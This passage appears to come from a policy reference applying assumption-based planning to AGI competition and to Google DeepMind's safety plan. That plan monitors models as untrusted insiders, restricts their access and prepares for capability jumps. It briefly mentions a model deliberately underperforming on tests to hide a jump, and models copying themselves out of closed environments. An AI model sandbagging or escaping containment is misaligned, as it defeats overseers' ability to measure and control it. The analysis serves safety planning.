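RAND's crisis exercises suggest that this assumption is load-bearing. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, found that participants who expected a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. The assumption is also vulnerable. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, expects AGI to bring military advantages but argues that they are uncertain and easy to overstate. If rivals caught up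 within a year or two, a country that had raced to build AGI first would have accepted greater risks of war and accidents for a brief lead.

During the Cold War, the superpowers built nuclear forces that could survive, or "ride out", a first strike, which reduced the temptation to strike first. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw on this history in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI ecosystem more resilient and to develop ways of countering rivals' AI-enabled military capabilities. According to an anonymous blog review, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), the measures include hardened and dispersed infrastructure and a new intelligence centre for AI. The strategy is meant to avoid disaster on the way to AGI and leave American leaders with as many choices as possible, rather than to win the race or slow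 it down.

Both of Frelinger and Mueller's main measures are shaping actions for the first-mover assumption. The first country to reach AGI would gain less if its rivals' data centres could survive an attack and their armed forces could counter its new weapons. The measures therefore make the assumption less likely to hold, much as participants in the Army workshop looked for ways to bring about a world they preferred. The same measures also hedge against the failure of another assumption, that the United States will reach AGI first, so planners have to name the assumption before they can classify an action as shaping or hedging.

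Other shaping actions are meant to influence rivals' behaviour. Eric Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called MAIM, in which great powers threaten to attack one another's AI projects. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* instead recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience, to avoid relying on threats of preventive war.

### Preparing for a long competition

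In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) considers what a country would need if coming first were not decisive. He compares the development of advanced AI to a sprint and its use to a marathon. The marathon's winner is whoever benefits most over time, after subtracting losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. He expects such losses to persist because, as Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents*, some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems, however good the safety devices.

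Jackson describes four scenarios, from a large net benefit to a large net cost. In the two middle ones, costs are close to benefits, and he shows a runner-up with 5% lower costs overtaking the winner. His example is notional, but a simple calculation shows how the time needed to catch up depends on costs. Suppose AI brings each country benefits worth 100 a year and costs the winner *c* a year. The runner-up starts two years later and has annual costs of 0.95*c*. Its cumulative net benefit equals the winner's *t* years after the winner's start, when (100 − 0.95*c*)(*t* − 2) = (100 − *c*)*t*, which gives *t* = 2(100 − 0.95*c*) / (0.05*c*).

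| Winner's yearly cost | Winner's yearly net benefit | Runner-up's yearly net benefit | Years until the runner-up draws level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 81 | 162 |
| 60 | 40 | 43 | 29 |
| 90 | 10 | 14.5 | 6.4 |

A 5% saving therefore matters within a few years only if the costs of AI consume most of its benefits. The example also assumes that both countries receive the same yearly benefits once they have the technology. This would be wrong if the winner could use its lead to pull further ahead or to deny the technology to others. Jackson shows why resilience could be valuable if the first mover's advantage doesn't last, but his example can't show whether that advantage will last.

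Jackson's measures are hedges against the failure of the first-mover assumption. Companies would limit what AI agents can access and how quickly they can act. Operators of power grids and other infrastructure would keep ways of running without AI, and data centres would be able to isolate one misbehaving system without shutting down the rest. Jackson calls barriers to the spread of an incident "firebreaks". Most of these measures would also help a country that kept its lead, which makes them easier to justify. Some need attention early, including fallbacks, which cost money to maintain but which operators cannot improvise during a failure once they have redesigned a system to depend on AI.

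### The case for racing

A country can have good reason to race even if it is unsure that the first-mover advantage will last. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 work *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage and that the free world's survival is at stake. If there is even a modest chance that he is right, racing may be worthwhile, because a country can recover from overspending on AI but might never recover from coming second. The argument is stronger if the leader's AI speeds up its research before its rivals' AI can do the same, because a lead of a few months could then keep growing. Resilience might then be useless, because the leader could invent new weapons faster than others could counter them.

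RAND compares the position of the United States and China to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each may push ahead for fear that slowing down would give the other a decisive edge.

The case for racing depends on more than the first-mover assumption. Let *p* be the chance that coming first brings a lasting advantage, *q* the amount by which racing reduces the chance that a rival comes first, and *L* the loss if a rival gains that advantage. Racing then avoids an expected loss of *pqL*. If *p* is 20% and *q* is 30 percentage points, this is 6% of *L*, which is large if *L* is the loss of a country's independence. But racing could also lead to war or loss of control over AI. If it raises the chance of an equally bad outcome by more than six percentage points, it does more harm than good.

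*q* may be small for the United States. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the country's real edge over China is about nine times as much computing power for AI, not a few months' lead in research. It could therefore slow down and still run more AI researchers and workers than China. Parrack considers that this might fail if China pooled its computing power when the United States could not, if export controls failed, or if the United States lost its lead by accident. The shared dangers of racing could also change what each side wants. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, uses game theory to show that accumulating risks, such as misuse of AI or AI that pursues the wrong goals, could create conditions for cooperation.

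A government that decided to race could still use ABP to test its strategy. One signpost would be the time that rivals take to match each leading AI model. If that lag kept shrinking, the first-mover assumption would look weaker. If it grew as AI did more of the research, the case for racing would be stronger, but so would the need for countermeasures in case the United States came second. Work on any countermeasures that take years to develop would have to start before the government knew whether the lag was growing or shrinking.

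## Applying the five steps to Google DeepMind's safety plan

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, April 2025) describes how Google DeepMind, Google's AI research company, plans to prevent AGI from seriously harming humanity. Here, AGI means AI that performs at least as well as 99% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper lists the assumptions behind the plan, so much of ABP's first step is already done. The ABP analysis below is original to this reference, including the judgements about which assumptions are load-bearing or vulnerable.

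The plan focuses on misuse, where a person uses AI to do harm, and misalignment, where an AI system knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend. To prevent misuse, the company tests its models for dangerous capabilities, restricts access to any it finds, and has a team try to bypass the restrictions. To prevent misalignment, it first tries to train models to pursue the intended goals, using AI to help people judge answers they could not judge alone. In case that fails, it also treats each model as an untrusted insider, limiting its access and monitoring what it does. Shah and colleagues called the approach exploratory and expected it to change, so this analysis covers the plan as of April 2025.

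### The assumptions

Shah and colleagues list five core assumptions and look in most detail at the years up to 2030, which makes 2030 a reasonable planning horizon. The table adds one assumption they state elsewhere and one they leave implicit.

| Assumption | What it implies for the plan | Load-bearing? | Vulnerable by 2030? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies will go on building leading AI systems in broadly the present way | Use safeguards that fit present training methods | Yes | Yes, if a new approach overtakes the present one |
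| AI will not stop improving when it matches the best people | Use AI to help oversee AI | Yes | Hardly: AI already surpasses people at some tasks |
| The arrival date of AGI is uncertain, and 2030 is plausible | Prefer safeguards that the company can apply at short notice | Partly: a late date would leave room for slower research | Hardly: this would take strong evidence of a late arrival |
| AI could speed up its own development | Use AI to speed up safety work | No: most of the safeguards would stay the same | Hardly: a possibility is difficult to rule out |
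| Capabilities will not jump sharply when inputs grow smoothly | Prepare for the next few generations of AI and leave more powerful systems for later | Yes | Yes |
| Dangerous capabilities will appear in leading models from a few developers (stated but not listed) | Restrict access to those models | Yes | Yes, if people can assemble dangerous systems from parts that are easy to copy |
| All the necessary preparations can speed up when AI progress does (implicit) | Set no limit on how fast AI may progress | Yes | Yes |

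Three of the listed assumptions are precautions. If AI stopped at human level, arrived late or never sped up its own development, Google DeepMind would mostly have prepared for dangers that did not arise. It would be a bigger problem for the company if current methods of building AI were replaced, because Shah and colleagues say they would then have to fundamentally reconsider their approach. If progress with current methods merely stalled, AI would be less dangerous and the plan less useful.

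The plan depends on an implicit assumption that, however fast AI improves, preparations other than research will also speed up or be finished beforehand. Shah and colleagues deliberately set no limit on how much AI may improve in a month or a year. They expect AI to speed up safety research at roughly the same rate as other AI research in the near future, because both involve work such as running experiments and creating datasets. But engineers also have to install secure hardware, outside testers have to negotiate access, and power grid operators have to repair weaknesses in their software.

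A growth model that Shah and colleagues use to discuss acceleration shows how this could go wrong. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software and *I* the research effort spent on improving it:

(1/*A*) d*A*/d*t* = *θA*^(−*β*) *I*^*λ*

Here *θ* is a constant, *β* measures how much harder improvements become to find, and *λ* measures how much extra effort helps. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers *c*, then *I* = *cA*, and the equation becomes:

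d*A*/d*t* = *θc*^*λ* *A*^(1 + *λ* − *β*)

When *λ* is greater than *β*, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^−(*λ* − *β*) times as long as the one before. If *λ* − *β* is 0.5 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next four take about 8.5, 6, 4.2 and 3 months. A preparation that takes nine months can be finished during the first doubling but not the second, even though capabilities never jump relative to research effort.

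Nobody knows whether AI research would behave like this. Shah and colleagues cite estimates of *λ*/*β*, which has to exceed 1 for each doubling to take less time than the last. The estimate for computer chess is 0.83, while the median for several other fields is above 1 but too imprecise to be conclusive. The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which makes its predicted progress too fast, and any growth in the stock of computers, which makes it too slow.

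### What depends on continuity

Shah and colleagues assume that general AI capabilities will grow fairly smoothly with computing power, data and research effort. This "approximate continuity" lets Google DeepMind test its safeguards on one generation of AI and correct them before the next. It also justifies leaving some dangers for later, including superintelligence and AI systems that edit their own internal parameters. The company can see a capability coming and prepare for it, for example by strengthening the closed environments where it runs its models before any model can copy itself out of them. Without continuity, it would have to guard against every capability all the time, which Shah and colleagues consider economically infeasible.

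The assumption allows for sudden improvements if they are rare, affect only a narrow ability and do not take a model straight from failing at a task to doing it reliably. Shah and colleagues reason that the dangers that most concern them involve complex plans, and a model that improves at only one part of such a plan will probably get stuck on another.

The evidence for continuity is better for broad measures than for single tasks. Shah and colleagues cite a study by Owen that predicted combined test scores to within 20 percentage points after a tenfold increase in computing power. Gadre and colleagues predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within one point, using a twentieth of that model's computing power. On single tasks, Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90% correct in one step. One was GPT-3's performance on a set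 of mathematical word problems. In the cases they describe, computing power had grown about tenfold or more, so testing models in between might have shown a gradual rise.

Some apparent jumps come from how a task is scored. If a model must get all 20 steps of a task right, its chance of success is *p*^20, where *p* is its chance of getting each step right. As *p* rises from 90% to 95% to 99%, the chance of success rises from 12% to 36% to 82%. Measuring *p* would show steady progress, but Shah and colleagues point out that people often care about the whole task, and that researchers may find the smoother measure only after the jump has surprised them. A company that tracked *p* for cyberattacks would still need to know at what value the attacks begin to work.

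Several events could break the assumption by 2030. Researchers might find a training technique that gets much more from the same inputs, or models might cross a threshold of coherent reasoning that unlocks many abilities at once. Shah and colleagues think both are unlikely to cause a large general jump in capabilities. They worry more that someone outside the company could find a way to get much better results from a model already on sale. Users would suddenly have capabilities that nobody had tested for safety, although the model had not changed. Shah and colleagues call the overall evidence for continuity "relatively robust", but these possibilities are enough to make the assumption vulnerable in ABP's sense.

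### Looking for a signpost

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. It reported in *The Epoch Brief* on 11 November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model, had scored 174. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch had found in September that the record was rising by about 14 points a year, so the five-point gain is a little over four months' progress.

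A rise like this could be a sign that continuity is failing, but it is not enough on its own. The assumption concerns progress relative to inputs, and Anthropic may have used much more computing power or research effort. The two records also belong to different companies, whose inputs may differ for many reasons. A better comparison is between a company's new model and its own previous one. If a doubling of inputs has usually added *k* points, the unexplained part of a gain is:

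unexplained gain = change in score − *k* log₂(new inputs / old inputs)

As an invented example, suppose that *k* is 4 and a company's new model scores five points more than its last. If the company used 2.4 times the inputs, the trend predicts about five points, which accounts for the whole gain. If it used only 20% more, the trend predicts about one point, and the other four could be evidence of a jump. To calculate real numbers, analysts would need the company's records of computing power, data and research effort for each model.

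Research effort is the hardest to measure, because it includes work done by AI. Shah and colleagues argue that continuity would still hold even if progress accelerated dramatically, provided AI were supplying much more research effort. This fits their definition, but it makes the assumption hard to disprove, since an analyst could explain almost any surprise afterwards by saying AI must have done more of the research. To avoid this, the company would have to choose its measure of research effort and write down a forecast before training begins.

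Single achievements have the same problem. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model produced a computer-checked version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* describes an earlier effort, published in September, in which dozens of AI agents took 11 days. The comparison shows a jump in capability only if the two efforts used similar numbers of agents and the later one could not draw on the earlier one.

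A general index can also fail to measure what matters for safety. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the index. The index could therefore rise five points while models still cannot carry out a long job reliably, and the plan's main dangers depend on that reliability.

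Dewar and colleagues warned that a signpost should not be open to deliberate deception. Companies have a commercial reason to train their models for well-known tests, which could make ordinary progress look like a jump. A model that recognised a test might also do badly on purpose and hide a real jump.

A more useful signpost would be a new model that beats the company's written forecast by an agreed margin on several unrelated kinds of work, including some that no published test covers. The company's staff could check for this during training, and an outside evaluator could check the forecast and the results. One such surprise would call for a review. Two in a row would be strong evidence against continuity, because the plan works only if surprises are rare. The Epoch index could serve as a public cross-check, but it comes too late to be the company's main warning.

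### Slowing the next step

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies must slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he outlined possible legislation that included a speed limit on AI improving itself. A company with a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. A government agency could make the wait much longer.

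The proposal is a shaping action, but it only partly protects the continuity assumption. A wait can't prevent a new training technique from producing a sudden gain, but it can keep that gain from feeding straight into the next model. This makes one surprise less likely to lead quickly to another and gives the company time to find out what the new model can do. The wait more directly supports the implicit assumption about preparation, because it adds calendar time for work that AI can't speed up.

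In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), who works at the AI Futures Project, modelled a 60-to-90-day wait that began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, however small. In the model, the wait delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of very wide ranges. Lifland supports the wait but wants a longer one, and would prefer to pause AI research and development while governments negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

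Google DeepMind could adopt a wait by itself, but a rival that did not wait would gain ground. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that one developer's restraint may achieve little if an incautious competitor races ahead. Anthropic's own choice suggests how strong this pressure is. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the company will wait 14 days, far less than Amodei recommends for everyone, though it may lengthen the period. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. In Lifland's model, a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

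### Preparing for a jump

For hedging, suppose that the continuity assumption fails in 2028. A Google DeepMind model finishes training and can plan and carry out long cyberattacks, although its predecessor could help only with single steps. The company would want to stop staff from using the model, isolate the stored copies, inform the government and return to the previous model for essential work. It would then have to retest its monitoring, which it had designed for a weaker system.

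The company can prepare for much of this now by deciding who has the authority to order a halt, keeping the previous model ready for use and rehearsing the response once or twice a year. A rehearsal might show, for instance, that engineers could no longer maintain an important service without the newest model. The jump could also make any AI system monitoring the new model ineffective, so the response should include simple measures that would still work, such as cutting off the new model's computing power.

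If a discovery outside the company suddenly improved a model already on sale, the company would need to have rehearsed a different response. Amodei's wait would not help, because the public would already have the model. The company would need to be able to restrict access within hours and decide beforehand which customers, such as hospitals, should keep some service.

The warning-time test shows which preparations are urgent. The times in this example are invented:

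| Action | Time needed | With three months' warning | With six weeks' warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build an isolated computing facility for dangerous models | Nine months | Consider starting now | Consider starting now |
| Arrange for outside experts to test a new model | Two months | Can wait | Consider starting now |
| Limit the number of staff who can use the model | One week | Can wait | Can wait |

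Even if Amodei's wait added a full 90 days to the three months' warning, the company would have only about six months, so it should still consider starting on the facility now. Faster progress makes more of the actions urgent. If research doubled in speed and halved the warning, the company could no longer wait for the signpost before starting the outside testing. With no warning, it could put off even the one-week measure only if it could tolerate a week of exposure. Someone could do a great deal of damage with a dangerous model in a week, so it would be safer to set up the controls in advance and practise using them.

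### Where another analyst could disagree

Shah and colleagues already do part of this work. They give evidence for each listed assumption, and they want separate teams to try to disprove assumptions in their technical safety arguments. They also propose preparing safeguards based on forecasts of when a dangerous capability will appear, which resembles the warning-time test. ABP extends this work to the broad assumptions about how AI will develop. For each one, the company would identify what it would see if the assumption were failing and what it would then need to have ready.

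Another analyst might reject the implicit assumption, because Google DeepMind may have already made its slow preparations or may intend to hold back a model until they are complete. RAND's teams could check such points with the people who wrote the Army's plans, but the assumption here rests only on a reading of the published paper. An analyst could also argue that "sharply" is too vague to determine whether continuity has failed, and that the company should replace it with a limit on how far a model may exceed its forecast.

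The plan also may not be ready for ABP, since Shah and colleagues call it a research agenda and a roadmap. The company's budgets, staffing and release schedule would be better evidence of what it actually assumes. If it gave its safety staff two weeks to test each new model, for example, it would be assuming that two weeks is long enough to detect a jump.
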